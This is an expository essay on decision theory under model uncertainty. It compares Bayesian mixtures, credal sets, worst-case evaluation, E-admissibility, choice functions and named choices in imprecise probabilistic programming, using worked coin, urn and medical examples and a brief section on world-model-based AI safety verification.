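# Second-order priors and credal sets as representations of "model A or model B"

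## Background: models, priors, credal sets and regret

An agent faces model uncertainty when it has several complete descriptions of how its world might work, knows that one of them is correct, and has to act before it finds out which. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has one of two diseases that call for different treatments, or an engineer may know that a batch of parts came from one of two factories with different failure rates. In the simplest case there are two descriptions, A and B, and the agent knows only that "A or B" is true. Statisticians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several mathematical objects to represent this knowledge. An agent uses the object it adopts to evaluate its plans, so agents who all accept "A or B" can act differently if they represent it differently.

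A *model* here is a description that gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations, for every way the agent might behave. For example, "This coin lands heads with probability 0.9 on each toss, whatever happened before" is a model, but "This coin favours heads" is not, because it doesn't specify the probability of heads.

### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 under model A and 0.5 under model B. Under both models, the tosses are independent of each other and of the agent's actions. In each round, the agent either bets on heads, which pays 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, or takes a sure payment of 0.6. The agent sees the toss either way, so it never has to give up money to learn.

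The bet is worth 0.9 per round under A and 0.5 under B. An agent that knew A was true would bet every time and average 0.9, while one that knew B was true would always take the sure payment and average 0.6.

A *prior* is the probability distribution that an agent holds before it observes anything. For the coin, the natural prior is a pair of weights on A and B, say one half each. Since A and B are probability distributions, this is a *second-order prior*, a distribution over distributions. The *posterior* is the prior updated on observations. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model assigns to what was observed, then rescales the weights to sum to one. After one head, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B, so the posterior weight of A is 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. After one tail instead, it would be 0.05/0.30, or one sixth.

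With equal weights, the agent values the first bet at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is more than the sure payment of 0.6, so the agent bets. If A has weight p, the bet is worth 0.5 + 0.4p, so the agent would make the same choice for any p above one quarter. A tail on the first toss would lower p from one half to below one quarter, and the agent would take the sure payment in the second round.

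### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Some agents have no grounds for assigning weights to the models. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities. It differs from having little confidence in a probability, because an agent with little confidence has still assigned one.

The standard illustration is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version with 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution is consistent with both preferences for someone who maximizes expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more probable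 than blue and the second requires it to be less probable.

A set of distributions can account for these preferences. Let the set contain every distribution that gives red a probability of one third, blue anything from zero to two thirds, and yellow the rest. The *lower expectation* of a quantity is its smallest expected value over such a set. For a bet that pays 1, the lower expectation is 1/3 on red and 0 on blue, 2/3 on "not red" and 1/3 on "not blue". An agent that ranks bets by their lower expectations therefore has exactly the preferences that no single distribution can produce. It is less clear how far this explains real people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pattern is rarer in some experiments than its fame suggests, and mentions a rival explanation, that people simply suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging it.

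A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions, with no weights on its members. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture (weighted average) of its members. For example, if a fair coin flip decides whether A or B produces the observations, the resulting mixture gives heads a probability of 0.7 on a single toss. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so some member attains the smallest expected value. All the heads probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9 inclusive form a credal set, but the pair 0.5 and 0.9 does not, because 0.7 is missing.

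The *convex hull* of a set of distributions is the set of all their weighted averages. For one toss of the coin, the hull of A and B includes every probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9. With several tosses, there are two ways to mix the models. In the *sequence-level hull*, the agent mixes A and B as distributions over whole histories, so one model governs each history from start to finish. In the *round-by-round hull*, a new mixture may apply at each toss. An even sequence-level mixture gives two heads in a row a probability of (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, while a new even mixture at each toss gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The first figure is higher because an early head is evidence for A, and A makes another head more likely.

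The definition of "credal set" varies between fields. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) requires a credal set to be closed and convex, and traces the term to Isaac Levi and the general theory of such sets to Peter Walley. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a credal set can be any set of probability functions, convex or not. The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that uses only lower expectations, because a set and its convex hull have the same lower expectations.

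Now suppose an agent offered the bet on the coin judges each action by its lower expectation over A and B, and picks the action with the highest lower expectation. The bet's lower expectation is 0.5, which is its expectation under model B. The sure payment has an expectation of 0.6 under both models, so the agent declines the bet.

| Action | Under A | Under B | Equal weights | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
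| Bet on heads | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Take the sure payment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two agents therefore disagree in the first round, before either has learned anything, even though they start from the same two models and neither has miscalculated. The cautious agent secures 0.6 whichever model is true. The other agent gets 0.3 more than that under A and 0.1 less under B. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that the cautious rule follows from a set of axioms about preferences, a result that Kosoy and Pathak cite in support of the rule.

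Walley also stressed the distinction between a correct probability that the agent does not know and a belief that is itself indeterminate. The coin is an example of the first, since it has one definite bias, which is unknown to the agent. A set of distributions alone can represent either situation, so it does not show which one the agent is in.

### Regret, learnability and realizability

Comparing these agents over many rounds requires a measure that does not depend on a prior. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. Its *regret* under a hypothesis is how much less it is expected to earn under that hypothesis than the best policy would. Always taking the sure payment has a regret of 0.3 per round under A, or 30 over a hundred rounds, and none under B. Always betting has no regret under A and a regret of 0.1 per round under B.

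*Bayes regret* is the average of the regrets on all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. With equal weights, it is 0.15 per round for always taking the sure payment and 0.05 for always betting. Policies can also be ranked by their largest regret, which is 0.3 for the sure payment and 0.1 for the bet. "Worst case" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean the lowest payoff or the largest regret. An agent that guards against the lowest payoff refuses the bet, which an agent guarding against the largest regret would prefer.

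A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if some policy has vanishing average regret on every member as the number of rounds grows. (If future payoffs are discounted, the limit is taken as the discount factor approaches one.) The class containing A and B is learnable, for example by a policy that bets whenever more than 70% of the tosses so far have come up heads and otherwise takes the sure payment. The share of heads settles near 0.9 under A and near 0.5 under B, so the policy eventually makes the right choice in nearly every round under either model.

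For some pairs of models, however, no policy has low regret under both. Suppose that the agent's first move is to go left or right, and that one direction leads to the highest payoff forever and the other to the lowest. If A and B disagree about which direction is which, either move locks in the lowest payoff under one of them, and later evidence can't reverse it. Learning theorists call such an irrevocable mistake a trap.

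A case is *realizable* if the true environment is one of the agent's models. A coin with a heads probability of 0.9 is a realizable case for an agent whose models are A and B. A coin with a heads probability of 0.7 is not, and neither is a coin that somebody swaps between tosses according to a scheme the agent has never considered.

Kosoy and Pathak regard realizability as a strong assumption in general, and as especially doubtful when several learners interact. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may not itself belong to H. In that case, if Alice uses a strategy from H, Bob needs one outside it, which makes Alice's assumption about him false. So at least one of them faces a non-realizable case. Finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner is an open question,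 known as the grain of truth problem. The same trouble arises when the environment contains agents as powerful as the learner, such as one that can predict what the learner will do.

One response is to let hypotheses say less. A *convex hypothesis* is a rule that gives a credal set of outcomes for each action or policy. In the game that Kosoy and Pathak study, the learner picks an action x, an adversary picks any distribution P from the set h(x) that the true hypothesis h allows for that action, and an outcome y follows from P. The learner sees y and collects a reward r(x, y). The value of an action is its lower expectation, and the value of the hypothesis is the best that any action can guarantee:

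v(x) = the minimum, over P in h(x), of the expected value of r(x, y)

V = the maximum, over actions x, of v(x)

Regret over T rounds is then T × V minus the learner's expected total reward. This compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will choose within it. Suppose the hypothesis is that the coin's heads probability lies between 0.7 and 0.9, possibly changing from toss to toss. The bet guarantees an expected reward of 0.7 and the sure payment guarantees 0.6, so V is 0.7. Always taking the sure payment has a regret of 0.1 per round. Always betting has a regret of at most zero, which becomes negative if the heads probability is above 0.7 on any toss.

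An ordinary model is the special case in which every credal set has one member, and the definition then reduces to ordinary regret. With larger credal sets, realizability is easier to satisfy, since the truth need only fit inside one of the hypotheses. Terminology varies. Kosoy and Pathak write about robust bandits (a bandit is a repeated choice among actions with unknown rewards), while *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts, uses "crisp causal law" for a convex hypothesis about a whole course of interaction.

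### Three representations of "A or B"

Bayesian model averaging averages the predictions of several complete models, weighting each by its posterior probability. A hierarchical prior puts a prior on the parameters of another prior. For example, if a coin came from a bag with an unknown share of biased coins, the agent has a distribution over that share. An infra-Bayesian mixture assigns probability weights to convex hypotheses and takes the worst case within each.

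The term "infra-Bayesian" comes from a mathematical framework for learning agents that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda on AI alignment. In the coin game, the framework's mixtures can reproduce either of the two opening valuations. The bet is worth 0.7 if A and B are separate hypotheses with equal weights, and 0.5 if a single hypothesis covers both.

### Verifying safety against a world model

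The choice matters in practice to researchers who want proofs that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Their definition permits a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them, and they call handling both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty a key challenge.

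Whether a verifier certifies a plan can depend on whether its world model is a distribution over models A and B or the set of both. Suppose the plan has no risk of harm under A and a 5% risk under B, and the specification allows a risk of at most 0.1%. With a distribution that gives B a weight of 1%, the average risk is 0.05% and the plan passes. With the set, if the bound must hold for each member, the plan fails.

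Both approaches have supporters. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) starts from a posterior over theories of the world, which a system can use to average their predictions. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), requires the bound on harm to hold for all models in a class, which is a stricter test. It describes credal sets as "an elegant baseline combination" of probabilistic and non-probabilistic uncertainty.

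Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using sets when the world model has to include people. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable, so they would specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and have the verifier check every one. Other parts of the same world model could still use ordinary probabilities. ARIA has since changed much of its programme, but in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann still asks for a framework that "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty".

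## Why worst-case evaluation cannot tell two models from their mixtures

An agent that ranks plans by their lower expectations acts the same way whether its set contains only A and B or every mixture of them as well. To see why, fix a plan and let f be any quantity that depends on what happens, such as the plan's total payoff. Let M be the mixture that gives A a weight of w and B a weight of 1 − w. Writing E for expected value,

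E_M(f) = w × E_A(f) + (1 − w) × E_B(f)

As w goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's expected value of f moves in a straight line from E_B(f) to E_A(f). A linear function on a segment is smallest at one of the ends, so including the mixtures doesn't change the minimum for any f. In the first section's coin example, the value of the bet is smallest at w = 0, which is model B. The same holds for longer lists of models, since a weighted average of several numbers is never below the smallest of them.

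If the agent's set and its convex hull have the same lower expectations before an observation, they still do afterwards. When the agent updates every member of its set by Bayes' rule, a mixture of A and B becomes a mixture of the updated A and the updated B, with new weights. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) uses this fact to update a credal set by applying Bayes' rule to the corners of the set and then taking the convex hull of the results.

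### Recovering a set from its lower expectations

If an agent's lower expectations come from a closed convex set K of distributions, then knowing the lower expectation L(f) for every quantity f is enough to recover K. It is the set of all distributions P for which E_P(f) is at least L(f) for every f. Every member of K meets this condition because L(f) is the minimum expected value of f over K. Any P outside K fails it because a hyperplane separates P from K, and that hyperplane corresponds to a quantity whose expected value under P is below its minimum over K.

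With finitely many outcomes, the correspondence also works in the other direction. A rule L is the lower expectation of some credal set if it has three properties:

- L(f) is never below the smallest value that f can take.
- Multiplying f by a positive number multiplies L(f) by the same number.
- L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g).

Closed convex sets and lower expectations therefore match one to one, which mathematicians call a duality. The procedure returns the whole segment between A and B, whether the agent started with just the pair {A, B} or also included a few of their mixtures.

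Recovering a credal set requires the lower expectations of all quantities. Bounds on the probabilities of events do not determine a unique credal set, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* notes. For example, suppose a marble is red, green or blue. One credal set contains every distribution that gives each colour a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. Another is the convex hull of three distributions, (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). The two sets put the same bounds on the probability of every event. But a ticket that pays 1 on red, 2 on green and nothing on blue has a lower expectation of 2/3 over the first set and 5/6 over the second.

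### A coin with two heads or two tails

The proof concerned the sequence-level hull. The round-by-round hull, which allows a new mixture at each step, is larger, and an agent that uses it loses more information. The difference is easy to see with a coin that has two heads under model A and two tails under model B.

The event that the first two tosses agree is certain under both A and B. A sequence-level mixture therefore gives it probability w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1. In the round-by-round hull, heads may have probability p on the first toss and q on the second, so the tosses agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is 1 if p and q are both 1, one half if both are one half, and 0 if p is 1 and q is 0.

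| Probability of | A or B | Sequence-level hull | Round-by-round hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on the first toss | 0 or 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Two tosses that agree | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Heads on the second toss, after heads on the first | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

If a ticket costs 0.9 and pays 1 when the tosses agree, a worst-case agent with the sequence-level hull buys it, while one with the round-by-round hull refuses it at any positive price. Both hulls discard the fact that mixtures were excluded, but only the round-by-round hull also discards the fact that one model holds throughout, so after seeing heads the second agent still has no idea what comes next.

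The round-by-round hull contains the sequence-level hull if the choice at each step may depend on the history. Under any mixture of A and B, the probability of heads on the next toss lies between the probabilities that A and B give it, so picking that value at every toss reproduces the mixture. A lower expectation over the round-by-round hull is therefore never greater than the one over the sequence-level hull, and it can be much smaller for events that involve several tosses.

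A modeller can easily adopt the larger hull by accident. If they describe the tosses one at a time, they will say that each lands heads with a probability between 0 and 1, which correctly describes the hull for any single toss. Sometimes the larger hull is the right one. If somebody can swap the coin between tosses, for example, the agent should not assume that one model holds throughout.

### Should an agent without weights admit every mixture?

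Since a worst-case agent makes the same choices either way, it could treat convexity as a mathematical convenience. There is also an argument that an agent with no weights ought to include the mixtures, whatever decision rule it uses:

1. The agent considers A and B both possible and has no view about how probable each is.
2. An agent in this position cannot rule out any weight w for A between 0 and 1.
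3. If A has weight w, the probabilities of the outcomes are those of the mixture with that weight.
4. A distribution that the agent cannot rule out belongs in its set.

The argument concludes that every mixture belongs in the set. Its weak point is step 4, which can be read in two ways. If the set lists candidates for the truth, the agent can rule out mixtures such as 0.7, because it knows that the coin's bias is either 0.9 or 0.5. If the set lists probabilities that the agent may reasonably act on, 0.7 is acceptable for a single toss, since a Bayesian with equal weights would use it.

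Isaac Levi, the philosopher most associated with convexity, had the second kind of set in mind. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) reports his view that any member of the convex hull is a permissible way to resolve a conflict among probability functions, and so may be used in decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi considered beliefs that are themselves indeterminate to be the interesting case. An agent that is undecided in this sense has no reason to rule out compromises between A and B.

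Kyburg and Pittarelli think the convex hull includes too many distributions. Their simplest example is a die made so that the probabilities of 1 and 2 are either 3/12 and 1/12 or 1/12 and 3/12, while each other face has probability 1/6. The even mixture gives every face a probability of 1/6, so the convex hull contains a perfectly fair die, which the manufacturing process was supposed to exclude. They grant that any betting rate between the two extremes is reasonable for a single bet on 1, but argue that over many throws every rate except the extremes leads to a loss. This seems to be an objection to offering the same rate forever, since an agent that learned from the throws would move its rate towards one of the extremes.

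They also describe a way to profit from an agent that bets on a mixture. Suppose the agent knows that a coin's tosses are independent and that its heads probability p is somewhere from 0.1 to 0.5. An even mixture of the two extreme biases gives a probability of 0.13 to two heads in a row and 0.17 to heads followed by tails. An agent that treats these as fair rates will pay $13 for a ticket that returns $100 on two heads. It will also sell, for $25.50, a ticket that returns $150 on heads followed by tails. The expected profit of the person on the other side of both bets is

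−250p² + 150p − 12.5 = 250 × (p − 0.1) × (0.5 − p) dollars

which is positive for every p strictly between 0.1 and 0.5 and reaches $10 at p = 0.3. Kyburg and Pittarelli say that such an agent is "booked in expectation", by analogy with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

However, the profit is zero at 0.1 and at 0.5, so the agent breaks even under both models if the coin's bias must be one of these. In general, if bets are fair under a mixture of A and B, the weighted average of their expected gains under A and B is zero, so they can't have an expected loss under both. The agent in the example loses because it put all its weight on the two extreme biases when its evidence also allowed the ones in between. The example is a good argument against picking an arbitrary member of a convex hull when many models are possible, but not against using a mixture when the agent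 knows that the true model is A or B.

Kyburg and Pittarelli's point about independence is harder to answer. Two events can be independent under both A and B, yet correlated under every mixture that gives weight to both. Kyburg and Pittarelli note that people often have good causal grounds for judging two things unrelated, and that such judgements make large probability models manageable. A convex set can't express "these events are independent, but I don't know their probabilities", because it will contain distributions in which they are correlated. Wheeler (2012), in *Objective Bayesian calibration and the problem of non-convex evidence*, raises a related difficulty for the philosopher Jon Williamson, whose theory requires evidence to confine an agent's degrees of belief to a convex set of probability functions. Wheeler points out that qualitative evidence can specify constraints that are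 not convex.

As a remedy, Kyburg and Pittarelli's *Set-based bayesianism* (1996) drops the requirement that sets be convex. It keeps Levi's decision rule, E-admissibility, which can permit different choices depending on whether a set contains only two models or also their mixtures.

### Choices that depend on whether the mixtures are in the set

*E-admissibility* allows an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one member of the set. It doesn't rank the options, and may allow several of them. With only two options, it allows the same ones for {A, B} as for the hull. Expected value is linear in the mixture weights, so an option that does at least as well as the other under a mixture must also do so under A or under B. With three options, the results for {A, B} and the hull can differ.

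Return to the coin with a heads probability of 0.9 or 0.5, and let the agent choose among a sure payment of 0.30, a ticket that pays 3/7 on heads, and a ticket that pays 1 on tails. The expected values are:

| Option | Heads probability 0.9 (A) | Heads probability 0.5 (B) | Heads probability 0.7 (even mixture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment of 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3/7 on heads | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
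| 1 on tails | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The heads ticket is best under A and the tails ticket is best under B, so an agent with the set {A, B} rejects the sure payment, while an agent with the hull allows it because the sure payment is tied for best at 0.7.

This menu comes from a general construction by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009). Their *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* proved that any two different sets of probabilities, convex or not, lead to different choices under this rule on some menu. For a distribution P that gives every outcome a positive probability, the menu contains a sure payment and one ticket for each outcome, priced so that all the options have the same expected value under P. Under any other distribution, at least one outcome is more probable than under P, so its ticket beats the sure payment. The agent therefore allows the sure payment only if P is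 in its set. Rules that only compare options in pairs cannot distinguish some of these sets. Schervish et al. compared three decision rules for convex sets of probabilities and found that two have this limitation and E-admissibility does not.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also give a medical example that shows why leaving out the mixtures matters. A doctor can give treatment 1, which is worth 1 if the patient is not allergic and 0 otherwise, or treatment 2, which is worth 1 if the patient is allergic and 0 otherwise. A third plan is to give treatment 2 if the day is sunny and treatment 1 if it is cloudy, with 0.01 subtracted from the value of the result. Expert 1 gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and sunshine 0.2. Expert 2 gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both experts consider the allergy and the weather independent. According to expert 1, the weather plan picks the right treatment with probability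 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56. Expert 2 gets the same probability.

| Plan | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Even mixture | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Weather plan | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

E-admissibility rules out the weather plan if the set contains only the two experts' distributions, but not if the set is their convex hull, because the plan is best under the even mixture. Seidenfeld and colleagues take this as a reason to leave the mixtures out, since both experts agree that nobody should pay to let the weather decide a medical treatment. A worst-case agent would choose the weather plan with either set.

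Whether the plan is foolish depends on what the doctor knows. If exactly one expert is right and the doctor doesn't know which, sunshine is evidence for expert 2, who considers it four times as probable as expert 1 does and also thinks the allergy is more likely. A Bayesian who gave the experts equal weights would also take the weather into account. E-admissibility over {A, B} then rules out a sensible hedge, as it does any plan that is second best under both models, however close it comes to the best. The doctor in the first section, whose patient has one of two diseases, might well want a drug that works fairly well against both.

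### Choice functions that can express "or"

E-admissibility is an example of a *choice function*, which takes a finite menu of options and returns those the agent has not rejected. De Bock and De Cooman (2019), in *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability*, start by interpreting the rejection of an option as the agent holding that at least one other option on the menu is strictly better, without necessarily saying which. In the coin example above, an agent that knows "A or B" can therefore reject the sure payment, because it knows that one of the two tickets beats it, although neither ticket does so under both models.

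De Cooman (2020), in *Coherent and Archimedean choice in general Banach spaces*, applies this idea to a coin with two identical sides. A gamble is desirable if the agent strictly prefers it to not gambling. An agent certain that the coin has two heads finds it desirable to win 1 on heads and lose α on tails, however large α is. An agent certain that the coin has two tails finds it desirable to win 1 on tails and lose β on heads, however large β is.

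Now suppose the agent knows only that the coin has either two heads or two tails. If it accepted both lists of gambles, it would accept winning 1 on heads and losing 2 on tails, and also winning 1 on tails and losing 2 on heads. Together, these gambles guarantee a loss of 1. The agent could instead accept only the gambles that both lists imply. But those gambles are attractive whatever the coin is like, so accepting them would express nothing about the coin. According to De Cooman, a list of desirable gambles is a series of statements joined by "and", so it cannot express "or".

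Lower expectations have the same limitation. In another of De Cooman's examples, an interval of heads probabilities represents the agent's beliefs, and a gamble is desirable if its lower expectation is above zero. For a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed, the convex hull is the interval from 0 to 1, which gives the uninformative list again.

The solution is to let the agent make statements about sets of gambles. A set is desirable if it contains at least one desirable gamble. For the coin, the agent asserts that for every α and β, the set containing the heads gamble with loss α and the tails gamble with loss β is desirable, without saying which of the two it would want.

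De Bock and De Cooman derive rules for reasoning with such statements. Most are simple, such as the rule that adding gambles to a desirable set leaves it desirable. The least obvious rule applies to two sets that each contain a desirable gamble. If we pair each gamble in the first set with each gamble in the second and choose a positive combination of each pair, the set of these combinations is desirable. This is because at least one pair consists of two desirable gambles, so its combination is desirable too. For example, if {a, b} is desirable, using it as both sets shows that {a, a + b, 2b} is also desirable.

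They then prove that every collection of statements that obeys the rules is equivalent to a family of ordinary lists of desirable gambles. A set of gambles is desirable if it contains at least one gamble from each list in the family. For the coin, two lists are enough, one for two heads and one for two tails, so "A or B" remains a pair of separate belief states.

These theories are more expressive, but they often don't settle what to do. In the medical example, an agent with only the two experts in its set is left with both treatments and no way to choose between them. A worst-case agent with the same set gets an answer, but both experts reject it.

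### Naming each unresolved choice

Choice functions address the loss that occurs even in the sequence-level hull, which does not record that mixtures were excluded. Computer scientists have worked on the other loss, where the representation does not record that one model holds throughout. This can easily happen when a large model is assembled from parts and several of them depend on the same unknown.

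Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, study a small programming language with two sources of uncertainty. One command tosses a fair coin. The other, which they call "knight", draws a ball from a new urn that contains balls marked "true" and "false" in an unknown proportion. Compare two programs that each end with red, green or blue:

- The one-urn program draws a ball and then tosses the fair coin. If the ball says "true", the result is red. If it says "false", the coin decides between green and blue.
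- The two-urn program draws a ball from each of two urns and then tosses the fair coin. On heads, the first ball decides between red and green. On tails, the second ball decides between red and blue.

In the one-urn program, green and blue are always equally probable, and the possible distributions form a segment from "certainly red" to "half green, half blue". The two-urn program also allows "half red, half blue" and "half red, half green", so its distributions fill a four-sided region. The lower expectation of a ticket that pays 1 on green and loses 1 on blue is 0 in the first program and −1/2 in the second.

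But ordinary rules for rewriting programs make the one-urn and two-urn programs equivalent. Programmers expect to be able to swap two unrelated draws, delete an unused draw, and move a draw into both branches of an if-statement or back out. If they move the one-urn program's single draw into both branches, each branch contains its own "knight" command, and nothing in the text then shows whether the branches share an urn. Treating the two commands as separate draws and moving both back out produces the two-urn program. Liell-Cock and Staton show that no interpretation of the language can satisfy all these rules and still distinguish the two programs.

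Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving each unresolved choice a name. Two draws with the same name always have the same result, even in different parts of the program, while draws with different names may differ. The rewriting rules remain valid because moving a draw into two branches also copies its name. A program becomes a function that gives one ordinary probability distribution for each way of settling all the named choices. To obtain a convex set, they consider every possible probability distribution over these ways of settling the choices and collect the results.

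For the coin with two heads or two tails, a program that uses one name for both tosses gives the sequence-level hull, in which the tosses certainly agree. A new name for each toss allows any probability of agreement from 0 to 1. In a medical world model, one component might predict test results and another the patient's response to a drug. If each component has its own unnamed choice of disease, the worst case can combine the test results of one disease with the drug response of another, and a verifier may reject a plan because of a patient who can't exist. Using the same name for the disease in both components rules this out. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that composing programs with names never gives a wider set of distributions than the leading earlier method, which composes convex sets directly, and can give a narrower one.

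Naming the models does not restore the exclusion of mixtures, because the final set is still convex. But the function from settled names to distributions keeps A and B as separate entries until that last step, so a decision rule that used the function instead of the convex set could still distinguish A and B from their mixtures.

When programmers combine two programs, they have to make sure choices meant to be separate do not accidentally share a name. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, automate this in a small language built inside Haskell, where each program's type records the names it uses. Their compiler translates coin tosses and named choices into the same kind of yes-or-no variable, and distinguishes them only when it computes the final probabilities.

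## What merging two models into one set costs a learner

An agent that merges A and B into one set and guards against the worst case can fully meet its own standard without ever learning anything. An example is the first section's choice between a sure 0.6 and a bet on the coin, which has a 0.9 probability of heads under A and 0.5 under B.

Under B, each bet earns 0.1 less on average than the sure payment, so a policy's expected total over T rounds is 0.6T minus 0.1 times the expected number of bets. No policy can guarantee an expected total above 0.6T, and only the policy that never bets guarantees that much. This holds for both the sequence-level hull and the round-by-round hull, because both contain B. An agent that always takes the sure payment therefore has zero regret against either hull, but if A is true, its regret is 0.3 per round. After a thousand rounds under A, it has seen about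 900 heads and given up 300 in expected earnings, and betting is still suboptimal by its worst-case standard.

We could relax the standard and accept any policy whose average regret against the hull vanishes over time. Some policies that learn would then qualify, but which ones depends on the hull. The first section's policy, which bets when heads exceed 70%, does well under A, B and every sequence-level mixture. But in the round-by-round hull, the coin can change between tosses. It can be the 0.9 coin whenever the agent is about to take the sure payment and the 0.5 coin whenever the agent is about to bet. The share of heads then stays near 70%, and the agent bets in half of the rounds, always on the 0.5 coin. It averages 0.55, which is worse than never betting.

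Another policy, called exponential weights, does well in all these cases. It tracks what "always bet" and "always take the sure payment" would have earned so far, then picks one at random, with the odds in favor of the higher earner growing exponentially with the difference. If the growth rate suits the number of rounds, T, the policy's expected total is at most √(T × ln 2 / 2) below that of the better option, or about 59 over 10,000 rounds. This bound assumes that whoever swaps the coin can't see the agent's random choice first.

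| Policy | Regret per round if A is true | If B is true | If somebody swaps the coin (against 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure payment | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet when heads exceed 70% | near 0 | near 0 | 0.05 |
| Exponential weights | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 or below |

A guarantee against the merged set therefore allows the agent to learn but doesn't require it to. Exponential weights achieves low regret against the best fixed decision in hindsight, a stricter standard that requires the agent to bet if A is true.

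### Updating every member of the set

Updating doesn't change the decision of the agent with the merged set. Suppose it sees nine heads and one tail and applies Bayes' rule to every member of the sequence-level hull. That sequence has a probability of about 0.039 under A and 0.001 under B, so the data favour A by a factor of about 40. A mixture that began with equal weights now gives A a weight of 0.975. But B is the mixture that gives A zero weight, and Bayes' rule leaves a zero weight at zero. After any sequence of tosses, B is therefore still in the set, the lower probability of heads is still 0.5, and the agent still declines the bet.

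An agent can learn if its set contains only the mixtures that give A a weight between 0.1 and 0.9. Its probabilities of heads initially run from 0.54 to 0.86, so it declines the first bet too. After nine heads and one tail, they run from about 0.83 to 0.90, and it bets. It would also have bet after only two tosses, if both were heads. Oddly, this agent's set excludes A and B, the only members of the hull that could be true.

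How fast the agent learns depends on the smallest weight it allows for A. If that weight is one in a thousand, the agent needs ten heads in a row before it bets, and if it is one in a million, it needs 22. Extreme caution therefore delays the bet fairly little, as long as the smallest weight isn't zero.

Philosophers call it *belief inertia* when the range of an agent's probabilities for a proposition stays the same however much evidence arrives. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses an agent who knows nothing about a coin's bias and whose set contains every prior over the possible biases. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, each prior has moved towards one half, but some began so close to an extreme that the agent's probabilities for heads on the next toss still range from 0 to 1.

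The problem can arise even when the set contains no mixtures. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (Hibshman and Weninger, 2021) gives an example in which an urn holds 100 red, blue and yellow balls, and the agent's set has one distribution for each possible composition. After drawing a red ball and putting it back, the agent can discard the compositions with no red balls, but the remaining distributions don't change, because the draws are independent under each of them. The pair {A, B} doesn't change either, since the probability of heads is 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B whatever the earlier outcomes were.

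Inertia undercuts one of the main reasons for using sets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a single probability of one half can't distinguish a coin the agent knows to be fair from one it knows nothing about. A set can, because the first coin gets {0.5} and the second gets the interval from 0 to 1. But if the interval is inert, no number of tosses will move the agent from the interval to {0.5}.

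### Can the agent exclude the stubborn priors?

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends sets of probabilities, accepts inertia in the case of the unknown coin. He thinks learning requires some prior opinion about how data should change one's beliefs, and a completely ignorant agent has none. He also mentions that people who disagree might avoid inertia by excluding priors that rule out some range of biases entirely, and priors whose initial probability of heads is too extreme, for example outside the interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

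Vallinder proves that these restrictions are not enough. His proof uses beta priors, which behave as though the agent had already seen α heads and β tails. After y heads in n tosses, such a prior gives the next head a probability of

(α + y) / (α + β + n)

With α = 3,100 and β = 400, the probability of heads starts at about 0.89 and is still 0.8 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. For any data and any value inside the initial interval, some permitted prior responds slowly enough to the data to end up at that value.

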